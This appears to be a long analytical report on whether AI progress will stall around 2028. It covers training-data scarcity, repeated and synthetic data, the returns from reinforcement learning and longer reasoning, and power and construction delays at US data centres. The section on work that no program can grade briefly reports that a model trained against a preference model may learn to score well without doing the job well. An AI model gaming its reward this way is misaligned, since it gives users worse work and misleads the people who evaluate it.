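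Code can also substitute for some of the text. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced half of a model's training text with Python code, its scores on language tasks did not fall.

Under the formula, further passes over the text are at worst useless, but in practice a model eventually starts to memorise the text and gets worse at predicting other text. The team saw this happen and left most of those runs out of the fit.

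### Little text and plenty of compute

Several groups have since studied how good a model can get when text is scarce but compute is plentiful. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual methods, making more passes over the text eventually raised the loss, as did adding parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

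Two old techniques fixed this. One is weight decay, which pulls all the parameters slightly towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the researchers' largest models was about 30 times the standard one. The other is ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. The researchers estimate that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two techniques combined, even with unlimited compute. If datasets keep growing at their recent rate, that saving would delay running out of text by almost two years.

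An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. But Kim and colleagues trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

Lovelace and colleagues corrected the 2023 formula by adding a penalty for memorising, which grows with the number of passes over the data and with model size. For 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, this moved the formula's optimum from a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes to one with 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 lower. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%.

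Baron and colleagues found that this recipe also fails with enough compute. On 100 million tokens, its loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as they added compute. When they adjusted weight decay to the size of each run and put additional compute into ensembles, the loss kept falling, to just under 3.20 at ten times the compute. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went furthest in *q0*, saving many versions of a model during training, combining them, and using 960 passes in total over 100 million tokens. The result matched what a simpler method would achieve with about 12.9 times as much text.

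Other groups are changing what the model learns from or how it learns. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) studies training a model on artificial sequences before training it on any language. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues for diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of a text instead of always predicting the next token.

The obvious problem is that Microsoft's dataset is 150,000 times as large as the one Kim and colleagues used. They expect the gain to carry over to larger datasets, but the 5.17 figure is itself an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. For some languages, the gain doesn't need to carry over to larger datasets, because filtering a large web collection in Basque or Slovenian leaves about 100 million tokens.

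Repeating training data may also work less well on huge datasets. A commenter on a forum post by Vladimir Nesov argued that a dataset with descriptions of 10,000 churches already repeats itself, even if no two sentences are the same. Someone replied that ordinary scaling laws already include this effect, since they are based on training with real, unoriginal text. That's true for the first pass through the data, but it's unclear whether the second and third passes help as much at 40 trillion tokens as at 40 billion.

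### Sparse models need more text

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the text will run out sooner than the usual estimates imply because developers are moving from dense to sparse models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse model, or mixture of experts, has many blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. Compute depends only on the active parameters, the ones in use, so a sparse model can be much bigger for the same compute and usually performs better.

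A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, also needs more text. Nesov cites measurements from January 2025 of how many tokens per active parameter give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. With one parameter in eight active, the best ratio was about three times that of a dense model, and with one in 32 active, it was about six times. He starts from 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, the ratio Meta found best for its largest Llama 3 model, and gets 120 with one in eight active and 240 with one in 32.

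The number of tokens follows from the compute formula. If D is r times N, then C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/r, so D = √(rC/6). This gives:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | One in 8 active, 120 tokens | One in 32 active, 240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 45 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 4 × 10^27 | 115 trillion | 283 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10^28 | 408 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,414 trillion |

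Nesov expected developers to have enough chips for a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and perhaps 5 × 10^28 in 2028. At the highest ratio, even the 2026 run would need more text than all of Common Crawl contains.

The argument is sound, but it moves the date less than the table suggests. The tokens needed grow with the square root of the ratio, so a ratio six times as high requires only about 2.4 times as much text, which is one year's growth in dataset size. Starting from 40 instead of 20 adds about five months. The figure of 240 comes from multiplying results from two different studies, and Nesov says only that it might turn out to be right.

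So far, training compute has also fallen short, at least at Anthropic. By Kaplan's account, most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a fortieth of Nesov's figure for that year. Even a very sparse model trained with that much compute needs at most 63 trillion tokens, or two passes over a dataset like Microsoft's.

A developer that ran short could also use a less sparse model or repeat the text. Nesov considers training the 2028 model on 100 trillion tokens 14 times over, but doubts that it would work well. By the 2023 formula, those 1,400 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 980 trillion fresh ones, and the 30% shortfall would raise the loss by less than 0.001. The newer results on memorising suggest that this is too optimistic for a very large model, but the shortfall would have to be far more harmful than the formula implies to stop progress.

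### Text written by models

AI models can generate enough text for training at a manageable cost. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than any disclosed dataset contains. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price of $15 per million tokens, 10 trillion tokens would cost $150 million, and a developer running its own model would pay less. A model with 8 billion parameters could generate those 10 trillion tokens with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.2% of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

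Model-generated text may be poor training data. Suppose a developer trains each new model only on the output of the previous one. If a rare fact appears on average once in each batch of text, there is about a 37% chance that the next batch leaves it out, and then no later model can learn it. Over many rounds, unusual material disappears and the output becomes more and more uniform, which researchers call model collapse.

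The effect is real, but developers don't have to train that way. They still have the human text, and Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing it in reduced the damage. In *q0*, each saved version of the model learned partly from the original text and partly from the version before it, and the later versions improved. The earlier version supplied a probability for every possible next token, which is more informative than the one token that came next.

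In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 200 million tokens of real web text and model-written rewrites of each document. Adding the rewrites was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much real text, but the gain levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much real text, and the gain showed less sign of levelling off.

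The main objection is that a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the rewriting. It was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge it added to the text. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation, but they lacked the resources to train a capable rewriting model from scratch on the same text. A frontier company has no larger model to do the rewriting unless it builds one for that purpose, as SemiAnalysis believed Anthropic had done with Claude 3.5 Opus.

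The case for machine-made data is stronger where a program can check the answer, as it can with proofs and code but not with an essay on the causes of a war. A developer can generate a million proofs or pieces of code, throw away the wrong ones and train on the rest. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned geometry entirely from machine-made problems.

### Images and video

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video, about 1.4 million years of footage, to about 1,350 trillion. They count 30 tokens for each image and each second of video. If all of it were as useful as text, it would roughly quadruple the raw stock of training data, which would then run out about 20 months later.

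Video almost certainly can't replace text token for token. A thousand hours of traffic camera footage contain very little that would help a model draft a contract. There is some evidence that training on several kinds of data together helps with each of them, but nobody has established how much video replaces how much text. A token of video takes as much compute to process as a token of text, so if a model learns a tenth as much from it, learning the same amount takes ten times as much compute. Video is probably more valuable for robots and for understanding physical scenes than as a replacement for missing text.

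Scientific data is produced on an even larger scale. One forecast was that genome sequencing would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, but it's also unclear what a language model would learn from most of it.

### Private and purchased text

Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding both to the indexed web would delay the date when training text runs out by about a year and a half, but they doubt that developers will be able to use it. Training on people's messages would gravely violate their privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also worse on average than web pages, and it belongs to competing companies, so no single developer could get all of it.

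Paying people to write more is too expensive to be a general solution. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or almost 90 trillion tokens, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. At $200 billion, that is over $2,000 per million tokens, more than 100 times what Anthropic charged for Sonnet's tokens.

Buying small amounts of very good text makes more sense. Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and their methods improved it more with 4 billion tokens than the standard approach did with 73 billion. Bryant (2026) derives a general rule in *Practical Scaling Laws* that as text gets more expensive, a developer should buy less of it and train on it more times. Villalobos and colleagues note that AI companies have spent far less on data than on compute, so they could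 pay more for it.

### Does progress stop when the text runs out?

The popular argument that AI progress will stop by 2028 because text will run out depends on several assumptions linking the number of web pages to the abilities of the best model on sale.

For a data shortage to stall scaling before 2028, developers would have to use up the good public text by about the middle of 2027, since a model takes months to train and release. This could happen, because the date is within the 2024 forecast's range, and using sparse models and training small models on extra text both make the text run out sooner. But the disclosed datasets contain 30 to 40 trillion tokens, and a typical 2026 model from Anthropic would not need many more. Companies are more likely to run out of the best text in particular fields than of text altogether.

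A model can also improve without new text. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, a larger model learns more from the same text, and small experiments suggest that better training methods could help as much as having several times more data. Without new text, progress in pretraining would become slower and more expensive, but it would not stop.

The substitutes would also have to fail, and the evidence on whether they will is thin on both sides. Model-written text clearly works for mathematics and programming, but nobody has published a test at frontier scale showing that it works equally well for everything else. In a shortage, models might therefore keep getting better at code while barely improving at tasks such as editing a novel. An index made up largely of technical benchmarks could keep rising through such a shortage.

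Finally, models can improve without better pretraining, contrary to the argument's assumption. RL and longer reasoning produced the progress from GPT-4o to o3.

In 2023 Dario Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling, and he didn't limit that estimate to the next few years. The chance that data alone causes a stall before 2028 should be lower. The greater danger is running short of text and chips at the same time, because extra passes over the same text, bigger models, ensembles and rewritten documents all use compute to make up for missing text.

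## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning: returns and limits

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning kept models improving from 2023 to 2025 while pretraining loss hardly fell. In late 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the RL gains that took little compute were nearly used up. If he is right, progress will depend more on pretraining, and companies would find it harder to work around another pretraining plateau.

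### How a model learns from checked answers

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem, and a program scores each final answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If four attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences.

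If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same mark, the model learns nothing from it. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about a 15% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts, so very hard problems usually waste compute. Problems that are too easy waste it too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final results when they ignored problems where every attempt got the same mark and dropped any that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

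A developer therefore needs tasks at the edge of the model's abilities, and has to keep replacing them as the model improves. The model's own attempts serve as training text, so RL can continue when web text runs short. But every task needs a grader, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives software tests, proof checks and simulator scores as examples. For a programming task, the developer also has to build an environment, which is a working copy of the software with tools the model can use. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 maths problems.

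RL also gets little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, while in most of Khatri's experiments it got a single score for an attempt of up to about 14,000 tokens. Ord estimates that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

### Paying for longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. According to Ord, using 100 times as many tokens often raises a model's score on a hard reasoning benchmark from about 20% to 80%. The gain averages roughly nine percentage points each time the number of tokens doubles, although some models' scores level off earlier.

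A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive.

A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the limit is 1 million. Beyond that, the model has to work from summaries of its earlier reasoning, and Ord guesses that extra tokens then help slightly less. Running several agents in parallel avoids some of the wait for longer reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports better results this way at a similar speed, but the company still has to pay for every agent's tokens.

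Training can also shorten a model's reasoning. Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking time during RL. On some tests the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again.

### Ord's argument

Ord makes two claims. The first is that RL helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its starting point. He estimated what the reasoning model would have scored with outputs as short as the older model's, and attributed the rest of its gain to longer outputs:

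| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest outputs were about 30 times the length of the older model's. But the older model might not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and Ord agrees that RL taught the newer model to do so. The table is therefore better evidence of how much computation it takes to use the gains than of what caused them.

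Ord's second claim, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is that RL gives poor returns to compute. He used two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME maths competition, 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. RL compute raised the score about half as much, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. By this reckoning, a developer needs 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

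Other OpenAI charts show roughly the same pattern. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the AIME score from 26% to 88%. o3, which had about ten times as much RL compute as o1, could match o1's performance with a third of the tokens. GPT-5 could likewise match o3 with a third of the tokens, but Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so that comparison adds little evidence.

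RL was still a bargain because it started so small. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. On Ord's estimate, every row below brings the same improvement, equivalent to about three times as many reasoning tokens:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
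| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggests that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, he expected perhaps one more tenfold increase in RL compute before scaling it stopped being cheap. A month later he allowed for one or two.

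He also estimated, more roughly, that a jump as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute. This figure combines his ratio with other researchers' estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, so an error in either would change the result enormously. Even if the figure were 1,000 times too high, that much compute would still be unaffordable.

### Epoch AI's reply and Redwood's distinction

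In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that much of RL's benefit comes through longer outputs, but calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. It objects that Ord read the slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord's November 2025 preprint had already included a version with relative numbers, which weakens the objection but adds no data.

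A better objection is that the slope depends on the training method. Epoch AI points out that the best recipe in Khatri's experiments improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a common RL method. If OpenAI doubled its slope, it would need only 100 times more RL compute, rather than Ord's 10,000 times, to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute when it was a small part of the budget, so there was probably room to improve. But Khatri's experiments used much less compute than o1 and o3, so Ord's ratio may have shrunk a lot or only a little.

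Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in inference cost would be reversed in about 1.5 to two years. This helps customers who can wait, but not a developer that needs another thirtyfold increase for its next model.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questions whether rising inference spending is a problem. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, compares the cost of inference with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a model uses $5 of inference on a task for which a person would charge $100, and its successor uses $50 on a task for which a person would charge $1,000. Inference spending per task has risen tenfold, but the model still costs 5% as much as the person. If the successor used $50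 on the original $100 task, AI would be losing its cost advantage.

Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the harmless kind, though his graphs use invented data. Ord replied that the cost curves of OpenAI's models often cross, and that newer models can cost more per hour of human work replaced, even at their most economical point. Greenblatt objected that METR's cost data come from cutting agents off early, so they understate what agents could do if they planned for a small budget. Ord accepted this. Settling their disagreement would require tests in which agents know their budget from the start.

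### Curves with a ceiling and curves without

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments and fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems the model has not trained on, R₀ is its starting value and C is RL compute. A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, the paper's recipe had a B of about 2, which means the model makes 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

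Their recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the common methods they compared it with had lower ceilings. The curve they fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

This ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems, and developers can raise it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer outputs also raised it, and a larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. OpenAI's curve probably kept rising for much longer partly because the company changed its models and tasks along the way.

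In company reports from 2026, success rates instead rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Meta found this for Muse Spark, and Microsoft AI reports the same pattern over thousands of steps for MAI-Thinking-1. This is consistent with Ord, because such a line means that each further gain of the same size takes the same multiple of compute.

A straight-line fit to early training results doesn't rule out a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and a curve that levels off to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and could often barely tell the fits apart. When they continued to step 350, the run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code began to flatten.

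### New abilities or old ones?

RL might teach a model to solve new problems, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To find out, researchers let the base model (the model before RL) try each problem hundreds of times. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that base models could already produce the reasoning that RL-trained models use. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines cases in which RL improves a model's success rate on a single attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts.

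Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a small base model and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the researchers used the RL model's choice. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised success on a single attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright" produced about a third of RL's gain. The base model could apparently carry out most of the reasoning but often chose the wrong next step.

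Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts is correct can overstate the base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once.

There is also evidence that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on maths problems raised a model's success rate on the BoxNet task from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt, and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Even this gain could come from making an approach the model already used very rarely more common. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RL gets stuck because the model never solves the problems that most need new reasoning, so it has no right answers to learn from, and that a planned sequence of tasks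 can overcome this. Epoch AI says RL has enabled models to do many of METR's tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference.

Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they can't establish what RL does at the frontier. The distinction matters less to an employer than it seems. A model that finds the right answer once in 500 attempts is useless for most jobs unless something can pick out that answer, and RL can train the model to find it reliably.

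If RL mostly draws out existing abilities, its gains will eventually stall unless pretraining improves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, among models of the same size, those with more pretraining were better starting points for RL. OpenAI's models reached lower loss during 2026, so they should have been better starting points too.

### Work that no program can grade

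No program can check whether a redundancy letter is tactful or a merger is wise. Developers can train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores for RL, but the original model may then learn to score well without doing the job well. They can also hire experts, though this is much slower than running a test suite. Meta, for example, worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data for health questions.

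Training a model on tasks with checkable answers sometimes improves its performance on other tasks, but not reliably. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths one got better while the other got worse.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord argues that benchmarks have become a poorer guide to what they don't measure, because RL mainly improves skills that companies care about and can grade. A shortage of good graders, like a shortage of text, could therefore fail to show up in a capability index.

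### The forecast against 2026

In that February 2026 discussion, Ord predicted perhaps a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. He expected developers to have room to increase RL about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and enough compute to increase it another tenfold after that.

The best score on Epoch AI's index rose faster than its trend in 2026. That counts only slightly against Ord, who had expected little change before 2027. It's also a poor test of his claim about RL, because pretraining improved quickly in the same year. Ord had said that adding chips to pretraining was producing smaller and smaller gains. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss seems to count against that view, unless most of it came from better methods and data. Leading companies rarely reveal how much compute they use for RL, so outsiders can't tell which of them have passed the point where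 adding more gets expensive.

Ord's compute figures allow a rough estimate of how much more progress RL could bring. He estimates that OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and the score that Kaplan reported on Anthropic's index rose by 6.5 points between those models. If another tenfold increase raised the score as much in 2027, it would probably be enough alone to avoid a stall, since the stall threshold is 3.5 points on Epoch AI's similar scale. A company that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining would need 5.5 times as much total training compute for that increase, and about nine times as much again for another tenfold increase in RL.

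## Electricity and data-centre construction

Scaling RL further would take many more chips and the electricity to run them. Developers are struggling to get that electricity, and many data centres will open late. But most models released in 2027 will come from sites that already have power or soon will, so the delays are more likely to slow progress in 2028 and 2029 than in 2027.

### Enough energy, but not where and when developers need it

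The Texas grid set its demand record of 85.9 gigawatts (GW) in August 2024. For half of that year, 42% of its capacity went unused, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Developers can't count on that spare capacity year-round, because it disappears on the hottest afternoons. Most want firm power, which the utility commits to supplying at every hour of the year. A region can have plenty of energy over the year and still have no firm power to offer at a particular site by a particular date.

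In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the think tank CSIS calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing. Works in Progress agrees that electricity is the bottleneck, but argues that the country has enough of it and can't connect new sites fast enough. That argument is mostly right, though some grids are also running short of power plants. The Texas grid operator forecasts that it won't be able to meet demand in summer 2028. In 2025 PJM, the largest US grid operator, could not buy as much future capacity as it expected to need.

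### From empty land to a running site

A developer first needs land and permits, including an air permit if it plans to burn gas. It then asks the utility for a connection. Engineers simulate the grid at its busiest hour with the new site attached, find the lines and substations that would overload, and give the developer a price for the upgrades. If an earlier applicant drops out, the engineers may have to redo the study.

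Applying for a grid connection costs little, so developers often apply in several places at once. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests from large users for more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) of SemiAnalysis estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that phantom data centres account for 311 GW of that.

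Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually from gas. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe, which builds data centres for OpenAI, bought turbines derived from jet engines because the larger ones used in power stations took too long to arrive.

Every site also needs transformers to step down the grid's high voltage. Before the AI boom, they took 24 to 30 months to arrive, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Finally, Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports a shortage of the electricians and pipe fitters developers need. InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026) puts the resulting rise in labour costs at up to 30%.

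The construction time in the table below comes from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026).

| Step | Waiting time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase to finished site | can exceed 4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Grid connection, Northern Virginia | up to 7 years | Cleanview |
| Grid connection, several other metropolitan areas | 7 to 10 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
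| Grid connection for a new power plant | median 55 months in 2023 | Works in Progress |
| Large power-station gas turbines | up to 7 years | Cleanview |
| Jet-engine turbines ordered in 2025 | delivery in 2028 to 2030 | Tom's Hardware |
| Transformers | 4 to 5 years | NYU DRI |
| Construction once permits are in place | 18 to 24 months | Goldman Sachs |

The total delay is shorter than the sum of these times because developers do several steps at once. The biggest companies hold land in many places and pay deposits on transformers long before they need them. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, getting from the start of construction to 1 GW took between 1 and 3.6 years. That sample leaves out sites still waiting for a permit, so it makes building look easier than it is.

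A data centre due to open in mid-2027 should already be under construction, with its electrical transformers on order. One whose developer joins the queue in December 2026 will almost certainly open too late to affect the models of 2027.

### How late is the building?

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported an estimate that about 40% of the US data centres due that year would open more than three months late. The estimate came from SynMax, which compares satellite images with promised opening dates. In Shackelford County, Texas, Oracle plans ten buildings for OpenAI. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but 2027 was more realistic. Oracle and OpenAI both said work was on schedule.

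SynMax's update two months later, *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), was more mixed. SynMax expected several projects to beat public expectations over the next few quarters, but about 4.5 GW had slipped to late 2027. Half of the projects promised for the end of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months before the deadline. Many of those promised for the end of 2027 had not done so by June 2026, also about 18 months before theirs.

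The more dramatic claim that half of the US data-centre capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled also spread that spring. It came from the data firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that Sightline counted more than 25 GW scheduled for 2027, with less than 10 GW under construction.

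Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that the two biggest builders alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They argued that most of the missing capacity was in announced projects that had no financing, equipment or grid agreement, and that nobody should have counted these for 2026. Over six months, their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented sites. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast and was attacking its competitors, but its argument is stronger than theirs.

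Construction at Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's first Stargate site, ran months late, but the site's power capacity still grew about fourfold in eight months. The third and fourth buildings were due in March 2026 and still weren't running in June. The site had roughly 200 megawatts (MW) in March, according to Cleanview's comparison with a rival site, and about 824 MW by November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

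Goldman Sachs found that, historically, about 72% of data centres due within the following year opened on time. It now expects about 60% to do so over the next year and 50% over the next two years. The Week's *Data centers*, an October round-up of press commentary, presented this as a warning that only half of planned capacity might be built in the near term. Goldman was estimating how much would open on schedule, which means much of the other half would open late.

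After allowing for delays, Goldman expected 11.5 GW of new US data-centre capacity in the last nine months of 2026, compared with 8.5 GW in all of 2025. These figures cover all data centres, not only those for AI.

There are signs that construction could slow in later years. Developers added 25 GW to their US data-centre plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, according to a Wood Mackenzie report covered by Munis (2026). Most of those plans were for sites that could not have opened before 2028 anyway.

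### What went wrong at Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter is a planned 2.45 GW campus in New Mexico where Oracle would run chips for OpenAI. The developers wanted to power it with two on-site gas plants. They applied to have each plant treated as a minor source of pollution, a category capped at 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year.

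Oracle withdrew the turbines in April 2026 and proposed fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and pollute much less. But the fuel cells needed the same new pipeline. New Mexico's land office had refused in March to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May the federal regulator began a full review that required a study of other routes. The pipeline company swore that no other route was workable.

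Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power from 2027 to 2029. On 10 June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the state's top land official rejected the pipeline in July. By October, Oracle had issued a force majeure notice, a legal step that protects a company from liability for events outside its control.

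The loss of Jupiter's power in 2027 is serious for OpenAI. It limits the company's growth but doesn't reduce its existing computing power, because the site had never supplied any.

### Moratoriums and local opposition

Lawsuits, moratoriums and protests blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of US data-centre projects in 2025, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by S&P Global (2026). By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to suspend new construction, and at least four counties in Indiana had enacted moratoriums. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban.

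So far these measures have mostly covered places where little was going to be built. Maine had less than 5 MW planned, and the four Indiana counties had no data centres. Developers who meet resistance often withdraw before a vote and try a county with less opposition. A ban in Texas or Virginia would affect far more construction.

Opposition to data centres could well grow, since 71% of Americans told Gallup in March that they opposed an AI data centre in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). The next big test is in Cochise County, Arizona, where SpaceX wants to build a 6 GW campus. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay a vote due on 9 December. Even if the county approves the campus, it is very unlikely to be used to train a model released in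 2027.

### Gas, batteries, flexible demand and several sites

xAI used gas turbines to open its very large Memphis data centre in 2024 without waiting for enough grid power. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so the company installed 422 MW of turbines on the site. Axios cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that would generate most of their own power.

This is harder at a larger scale. Problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants, while a typical building without chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion. The first site to pass 1 GW, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, used grid power.

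New nuclear reactors can't supply data centres by 2027. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* projects that gas turbines and engines will dominate for two to five years, and that new reactors and long-distance transmission lines will take five to ten.

A quicker approach is to reduce data centres' need for firm power. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Duke University study which found that roughly 100 GW of data centres could connect to existing US grids without new power plants or lines if they cut their use when the grid is under strain. They could run on batteries for a few hours or pause some of the work. Pausing suits training better than it suits answering customers, who are waiting for a response. A training program can save the model's state and resume later, and pausing for 50 hours a year would take up only 0.6% of the time.

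This depends on utilities changing their rules. In June regulators were still considering faster connections for flexible sites, according to UDLAP's *America's Data-Center Build-Out*. Google had arranged for homes and businesses in the PJM region to cut their use at peak times by up to 100 MW, a thousandth of the Duke figure.

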